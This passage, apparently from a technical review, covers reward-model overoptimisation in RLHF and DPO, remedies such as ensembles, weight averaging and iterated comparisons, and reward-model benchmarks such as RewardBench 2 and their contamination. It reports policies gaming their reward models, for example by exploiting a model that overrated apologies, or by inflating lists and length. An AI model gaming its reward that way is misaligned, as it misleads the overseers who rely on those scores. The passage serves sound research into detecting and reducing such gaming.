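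Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and it began to overoptimise at a larger divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen something similar with human judges, who found summaries from PPO and best-of-N about equally good at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. A limit of 10 nats can therefore be cautious for reinforcement learning but too high for best-of-N.

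### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. When the penalty on distance was weak, the largest models did best after seeing only about a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

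One explanation is that preference pairs cover few of the responses a policy could write. Many policies can fit the same pairs while giving very different probabilities to other responses, and some of these policies make bad responses likely.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model too. These results therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the policy made little difference.

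Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form they had used for best-of-N, fitted about as well as their formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a rise followed by a fall than for either formula.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, a policy trained on M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than

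σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and log(1 + 2pM) is smaller sets the limit.

However much data there is, a policy with KL divergence K from the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K) in expected reward. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, which follow a normal distribution with variance σ². For any positive t, an inequality from information theory then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

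The limit from M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. On average, about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt, so the policy can't do better than choosing the best of those. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives a limit of about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

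No method of training a reward model can beat these limits within the simplified model. Aouad and colleagues show that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of them. They recommend increasing K roughly in line with log(pM), since a smaller K forgoes some of the possible gain and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula gives an upper limit that levels off, so it doesn't itself explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

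The weakest assumption is that responses have independent rewards. A real reward model can use what it learns from one correct proof to judge another, even if nobody compared the second one. The factor p represents this generalisation, but it is hard to measure.

To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached. They also approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the same responses. In some runs they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

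The table shows how closely each curve fitted the results, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit. Each fit used ten reward models and had two free parameters.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
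| 4 billion | Exact | Tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or its square root, but they give much weaker evidence on whether the gain follows √(log M) or log M. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the data adds 0.13 to √(log M) at the lower end of that range and 0.10 at the upper end, while it always adds the same amount to log M. Plotting one against the other therefore gives an almost straight line. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

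The test also doesn't match the theory exactly. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples reaches only about 8 nats, while log M is as high as 12.6. If p were close to 1, K would be the limit for most of the larger datasets, and adding data shouldn't raise it. If p were small enough for the data to be the limit, the gain should depend on log(pM), which grows proportionally faster than log M. The practical finding is more secure than the exact formula. Each doubling of the data brought a modest gain, with no sign of the rapid growth that a square root would give.

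### What a synthetic gold model can't show

A gold model makes it practical to compare millions of responses, but it is also a reward model, so its scores can differ from human preferences. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, although most people would probably prefer the sponge.

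Synthetic experiments may also make overoptimisation look milder than it is. The proxy and the gold model can share mistakes, especially if they are built from similar language models. When a policy exploits a shared mistake, both scores rise and the exploit looks like an improvement. The gold model can also underrate good responses that are unlike its training data. In either case, the gold score may peak at a different point from people's approval.

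Raychev and colleagues trained a story-writing policy using verdicts from a judge that reasoned before answering. On a reference model's Elo scale, the policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by the 460th training step. By then, a policy trained with an untrained judge had reached 542. The reference model learned from votes on human-written stories, so it may judge stories from a heavily optimised policy less well. The researchers say that their results don't establish a ranking by human standards.

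*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that PPO training on labels from simulated annotators did not make people prefer a model's answers more often. People preferred the starting model's answers to a baseline's 44% of the time, and the trained model's 43% of the time. Training on labels from GPT-4 raised the figure to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%. However, the simulator ranked training methods in the same order as experiments with human preferences did. Synthetic labels may therefore be good enough for comparing methods even when they poorly predict how much people will like the result.

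### Evidence from people and from correct answers

Stiennon and colleagues provide the most direct human evidence. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by Reddit users. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the summaries with higher reward model scores less.

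One of the overoptimised policies reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, while the team's final policies reached only 14 to 18. The experiment shows that overoptimisation can also occur with human labels, not only synthetic ones. But it involved one small reward model and one kind of short summary, so the KL divergence at which approval peaked can't be assumed to apply to a modern chat assistant. Even human approval is an imperfect gold standard, since Wen and colleagues found that training could raise people's approval of answers without making them much more accurate.

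Tasks with checkable answers avoid both problems. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each mathematics problem and had four reward models choose among them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, choosing from more samples never clearly lowered the share of correct answers. When one of them received only the answer, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. The fall mostly disappeared when the input kept its usual format with the question hidden, so the unfamiliar format seems to have done more harm than the missing information.

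They also examined public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering five kinds of task and 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures were rare, and all of them were in code generation. This is reassuring for developers who use best-of-N with a small N, but it doesn't rule out problems with a larger N. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of responses by score would influence about 3% of selections with 32 samples, but 63% with 1,000.

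## Ways to keep a reward model reliable as the policy changes

Developers can limit overoptimisation by keeping the policy near familiar responses, discounting scores that look unreliable, or updating the reward model as the policy changes. Only updates that use fresh human judgements add new information about what people want. The other methods make better use of information the developer already has, so they can't correct errors that the existing data doesn't reveal.

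### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can sample fewer responses, stop training early or use a larger KL penalty. None of these requires new training labels, but choosing a good limit requires some outside judgement, such as people's comparisons of several saved versions of the policy.

With best-of-N sampling, a smaller N also saves a lot of computation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, for a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats. Sixteen responses per prompt would take less than one GPU-hour at the same rate and reach 1.8 nats.

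The value of a KL penalty is less clear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation when PPO used a single reward model, but the final policy performed significantly worse than weaker penalties allowed. The two results are compatible, since a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also stop the policy before it reaches its best performance.

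The choice of reference policy also affects performance. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, then made the current policy the new reference and continued training with the same reward model. The gold reward model gave the policy a win rate of 67.5% against reference summaries, compared with 59.6% when the reference policy stayed fixed. The penalty for moving away from the original reference policy had therefore limited useful changes as well as harmful ones.

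A KL limit from one paper may not carry over to another, because researchers estimate the divergence differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log ratio, since the plain average is noisy and can be negative. If every response had a log ratio of 4, the plain average would be 4 nats, but their estimate would be 8.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If one model overrates a response and the others don't, their disagreement is a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

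- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how much disagreement costs.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-N sampling, the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimisation, but its worst-case and variance-penalised scores didn't. With PPO, these two scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of performance. An ensemble of four reward models worked about as well as one of five.

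The worst-case score is meaningful only if the models' scores have a common zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. If one model scored every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, its score would nearly always be the lowest, so the ensemble would rank responses as that model alone does. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero.

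### Why ensembles still make mistakes

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a question, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off topic | −1 | 6.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.33 | −1.0 | −4.11 |
| Long list that misses the point | −1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

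Only model 1 overrates the off-topic answer. The mean ranks that answer above the correct one, but both cautious scores rank it last. All three models overrate the long list, so it ranks first under every rule. Its scores vary exactly as much as the correct answer's, so changing λ wouldn't move it below the correct answer.

Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with variance S and an independent part with variance I. Averaging k models gives an error variance of S + I/k. If S and I are both 1, using five models instead of one reduces the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can't bring it below 1. Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part.

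Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much reward models' errors overlap. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then finetuned each one on human preferences five times to produce five reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses.

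Varying the pretraining therefore made ensembles more useful. In best-of-N tests on summarization, the summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the ensembles.

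Ensembles of reward models still shared serious errors even when their members were pretrained differently. A policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensembles rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can be good at recognising close decisions but overconfident about responses far from their training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

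Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results with ensembles, but their gold reward was itself a model and may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

### Cost and weight averaging

Scoring with five reward models takes roughly five times the computation, and giving each one different pretraining requires pretraining five language models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of the network and differ only in the final layer or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. It also cites a comparison in which adapters protected against reward hacking better than separate final layers did. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from one trained reward model instead of an ensemble.

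In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) finetune several reward models and average their weights instead of their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. The method relies on the finding that networks finetuned from the same pretrained model can be averaged this way, since averaging unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model. But shared pretraining also makes the models' errors more alike, so weight averaging can't use the variety from separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

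### Collecting new comparisons

A more direct remedy is to retrain the reward model for the responses the policy now gives. The three methods below have different requirements.

| Method | New preference labels | Other requirements | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | Yes, in every round | Responses from the current policy | A new reward model and another policy training run in each round |
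| Importance weighting | No | The probability of each training response under the original and current policies | 19% more training time in one experiment |
| R2M | No | The policy's internal states at every step | Small, because most of the reward model stays fixed |

Developers can ask people to compare pairs of responses from the current policy, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

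*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between the two answers to each prompt. The team then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it, with a very weak KL penalty that let the policy change a lot.

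In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round of policy training restarted from the original supervised model. This held even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 pairs, so the improvement didn't depend on having more data. Keeping the pairs from every round worked best. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

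Restarting the policy discards earlier progress along with any overoptimised behaviour it has learned. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy didn't recover from overoptimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Combining small reward models from different rounds gave little benefit, but ensembles of larger ones came close to the results from pooling all the data.

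The simulated annotator applied the same standard in every round and caught every violation of it. Human annotators are less reliable, so fresh comparisons may help less in practice.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, through several rounds of sampling, finetuning and DPO. They also note that ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, periodically resets the reference policy, as they did in their own experiment. Neither a new round of policy training nor a reset necessarily adds new human preferences. OpenAI did add them in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which included users' ratings in the reward, but such feedback can also introduce a bias such as sycophancy.

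### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. If the pairs came from a policy π₁ and the current policy is π, the method multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(chosen|x) · π(rejected|x)] / [π₁(chosen|x) · π₁(rejected|x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, because dividing by π₁ cancels the probability of sampling the old pair. The weights matter when a reward model can't be accurate everywhere, because they make training favor accuracy on the responses the policy now gives.

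The full procedure trains a reward model, trains the policy on 100,000 of its own responses, then retrains the reward model with the new weights. It also moves the KL reference to the current policy before continuing. The table shows the win rates of a 1-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries, with one run per row.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value estimates and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
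| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full procedure, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full procedure, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from 59.6% to 71.7%. The rest could be partly due to chance, since repeated runs of similar experiments typically varied by two or three points. The experiment is therefore better evidence for moving the reference than for reweighting the comparisons.

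The weights also had less effect than the formula suggests. A response's probability is the product of many token probabilities, so the raw weights vary enormously and a few pairs could dominate training. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001. A raw weight of e^−50, which is almost zero, then becomes about 0.95.

Across all the models tested, the three-stage procedure beat ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chat. The method needs the probabilities from the policy that wrote the training responses, which rules out many public datasets. Reweighting the pairs also can't show that people dislike a particular trick if no pair in the data contains it.

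### Using the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

The researchers looked for signs of such failures in the policy's hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

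Their method, R2M, gives these hidden states to the reward model as an extra input. An added layer extracts information from them and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The weight on the new information starts at zero and rises to 30% or 40% during training, depending on the policy.

R2M also updates the added layer and the scoring layer after every policy update. For each prompt, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses as a preference pair. It then trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and an extra term that spreads the scores apart.

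With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without using the hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

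R2M's reward model labels its own training pairs, so it may reinforce its own mistakes. If an apologetic response wrongly scores highest, the update treats it as preferred. The hidden states can help distinguish apologetic responses from normal ones, but the update adds no new labels for which kind people prefer. The higher win rates therefore don't establish that R2M would have prevented the apology failure.

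### Noticing overoptimisation during training

The clearest sign of overoptimisation is that the proxy reward keeps rising while outside judgements level off or fall. Regular human checks can be small. If people compare the current policy with an earlier version on 200 prompts, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but not a gradual one.

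Measuring the policy with a separate reward model takes fewer resources, but that model should differ from the one used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues describe earlier work that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy changed. Both reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data, so shared errors may have hidden part of the problem. In Eisenstein and colleagues' own tests, a general language model that hadn't trained on the preference data detected more decline than a reward model that had.

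Growing disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean score. It rose by only about 20% when the reward also included a penalty for variance. Low disagreement is less reassuring with the penalty, because the policy is rewarded for keeping it low.

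Average scores can miss problems among the highest-scoring responses. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found mismatches at high KL divergences that the averages didn't capture. Reading some of the highest-scoring responses is a simple way to look for such problems. If the reward model changes during training, developers should rescore a fixed set of responses, because the old and new scores may not be on the same scale.

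None of these comparisons will reveal an error that every judge shares, so developers also need to track features of the responses themselves, such as length, the share of answers with lists, the amount of copying and the frequency of phrases such as apologies. A rise in lists from 8% to 50% would be obvious even if every reward model gave those answers high scores. The change might be an improvement, but it shows which responses people should examine. If they find that quality has fallen, returning to an earlier version of the policy is safer than continuing to train, since Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies were hard to repair.

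## Benchmarks with known correct answers

Developers have to choose a reward model before they train a policy on its scores, and training a trial policy with every candidate would be expensive. A cheaper test is to have each candidate score responses whose correct order is known. If one answer says that a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° is acute and another says it is obtuse, a good reward model should score the first, correct answer higher. Correctness doesn't depend on annotators' tastes, so disagreement between them doesn't limit accuracy as it does with ordinary preference data.

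### Ranking accuracy

Each item in this kind of benchmark has a prompt x, one correct response and K wrong ones. The reward model scores every response separately, and it gets the item right only if the correct response comes first:

ranking accuracy = share of items where r(x, correct) > r(x, wrong_k) for every k from 1 to K.

If each item has one correct response and K wrong ones, a reward model that scores at random is equally likely to rank any of them first, so it gets 1/(K + 1) of the items right on average. That is 50% with one wrong response and 25% with three. The 25% is higher than the 12.5% (0.5³) that three independent comparisons would give, because all three comparisons share the correct response's score. If that score is high, the correct response will probably beat all three wrong ones.

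Extra wrong responses also make the test stricter for good reward models. Suppose each item has three wrong responses, and a reward model scores the correct response above any particular wrong one 90% of the time. If its mistakes always fall on the same items, it still gets 90% of the items right. If they never fall on the same items, each wrong response makes it fail a different 10% of the items, and it gets only 70% right.

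### The first RewardBench

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to about 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely shared alternative. It contains 2,985 items, mostly adapted from existing tests of language models, each with one preferred and one rejected response.

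| Part | Items | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a much higher rating | From a weaker model, or with a much lower rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but answers a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution | Code with a bug or a model's incorrect solution |

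ArmoRM had the highest score in the 2024 paper, 89.0%. That score included some older preference datasets at half weight. Later work often leaves these out, and without them ArmoRM would have scored 90.8%. The Chat category was already too easy, since most of the top 20 models got more than 90% of it right. Chat Hard was much harder, and ArmoRM scored only 76.8% on it.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that the record had risen from 95.1% to 97.8% by July 2025. Scores that high leave little room to tell good reward models apart. Wu and colleagues found that some of the mathematics items can also be solved by their formatting. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results on it alongside RM-Bench, which controls for style.

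### Contamination

A benchmark is less informative if its items appear in the training data. In 2024, a reward model trained on Skywork's public collection of 80,000 preference pairs led the RewardBench rankings. Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, searched the collection for runs of at least seven words that also appeared in the benchmark's prompts. He found matches for 673 of the 2,985 prompts (23%), including 233 of the 447 in mathematics.

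The overlap seems to have been accidental. Most of it came from a dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty chat template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model reproduced them.

The effect on scores is less clear. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that scores went up when the team removed about 5,000 matching pairs and retrained with the same settings. One possible reason is that seeing a prompt in training doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's two responses is correct. By the paper's count, 460 matches remained in the cleaned data.

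Wang found stronger signs of a problem in a later Skywork model, trained on 40 million unpublished pairs. Wang tested it on 154 pairs from JudgeBench, another benchmark of correct and incorrect answers. The prompts in these pairs ask for the final answer letter to be repeated five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing this instruction and the repeated letters shouldn't change which response is correct, but when Wang did so, the model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost only 4.6 to 5.9 points.

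This suggests the model had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format, though it doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data. Searching for matching words wouldn't settle whether it was, because that method misses paraphrases and reordered multiple-choice options. Wang recommends keeping some test items private and marking which developers publish their training data.

### Building RewardBench 2

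*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, was designed to be a harder test with new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, obtained with the users' consent. The team checked that the prompts didn't overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Except in the Ties category, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.

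| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the team checked the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree, and people spot-checked |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule, then people checked every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | Models' most common answer served as the key, then people checked every item |
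| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect answers to a question with many correct ones | People checked the items |

For Factuality, the team sampled ordinary answers and told models to add subtle mistakes. One answer about cricket included a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude then picked the most accurate of the four in each item. The team discarded about 30% of items because the two models disagreed.

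For Focus, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions were used as the wrong responses. In one example, the user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion, so each could be a good answer to a different question.

For precise instruction following, a poor answer that obeys the rule isn't clearly better than an excellent one that breaks it. The team therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped rules that made answers much worse, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

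In most other domains, the responses came from a wide mix of models. This matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. If all the correct responses had come from Llama, for example, reward models built on Llama would have had an advantage.

### Scoring ties

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer one of them. The Ties score measures whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. It also measures whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The table shows invented scores for two reward models.

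| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Blue | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap between the best and worst correct answers | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the worst correct answer and the incorrect one | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both models score brown lowest, but only model 1 passes the second test. A policy trained on model 2's scores would gain 3 points by switching from blue to red, but only half a point by switching from brown to blue. The scores would therefore push the policy more strongly towards repeating one correct answer than towards avoiding the wrong one.

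### How much harder the new version is

When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, the best model scored 77.2%. On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of the drop comes from comparing the correct response with three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model fails on a share e of pairs, its accuracy with three wrong responses of the same difficulty can be as low as 1 − 3e. The table applies this bound to reward models trained on three public datasets in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

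| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Lowest score the format alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 85.0% | 64.7% | 55.0% |
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus 2 | 86.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% |

The format could explain the whole drop for the reward model trained on UltraFeedback, but not for those trained on the other two datasets, so the new items are probably harder too. This calculation is approximate because Ties is scored separately. The new version also separates models that scored about the same on the old one. The reward models trained on UltraFeedback and Prometheus 2 were 1 point apart on RewardBench but almost 14 points apart on RewardBench 2.

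At release, leading models scored lowest in the precise instruction-following domain (below 40%), followed by mathematics (below 70%). The table shows some of the results from the ICLR version of the paper, which includes newer models. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are language models acting as judges. The team had judges both choose the best of four responses and rate each one from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better.

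| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
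| **Average** | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 |

For a developer training a policy for mathematics, that row is more useful than the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the Skywork model there, although its average is lower.

### Whether the test still separates strong models

Scores kept rising in 2026. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) gives a judge model written procedures, criteria and checking tools to consult. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.0% as a judge with these aids and 81.1% without them. Adding material prepared for individual items raised the score to 86.0%, but an ordinary reward model doesn't get that help. The only closed models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

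RewardBench 2 still separates strong reward models from weak ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared over 20 models and found scores ranging from 45.5% to 78.2%. The benchmark is less useful for ranking the top models. Its overall score is an unweighted average of six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. As a result, an average of 84% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, which is larger than the gap between 84.1% and 85.0%. Scores on Safety and Focus also have little room left to improve, while scores on precise instructions and mathematics still have plenty.

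Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because it doesn't suit the paper's method, and sets aside 500 of the remaining items to develop its judging instructions. Leaving out Ties would by itself widen the Skywork model's lead over LMUnit from 2.0 points to 4.2.

### Specialised benchmarks

General benchmarks contain few examples of some important uses, so researchers have built narrower ones. Malik and colleagues list several:

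- **M-RewardBench** carries the first RewardBench over into other languages.
- **RAG-RewardBench** covers answers that draw on retrieved documents.
- **AgentRewardBench** tests automatic judgements of what AI agents did on websites.
- **PRMBench** is for process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer.

More recently, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) added a test for long research reports.

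The legal benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 shows that a general score may not carry over to a specialised field. Its tasks are in Chinese and range from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 table above, scored only 70.9% on the legal benchmark. A related model built on Qwen3-8B scored lower than it on RewardBench 2 (78.4%) but higher on the legal benchmark (78.1%). The reversal may be due to language as much as law, since Qwen models may be better at Chinese.

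LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised for legal work, scored 74.7%, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Giving the judge a reference answer was more useful than legal specialisation, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.8% with one.

The "correct" labels are also less certain in this field. When the researchers had people recheck 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier labels, two people agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the best models' apparent errors on the benchmark may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

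### What correctness doesn't cover

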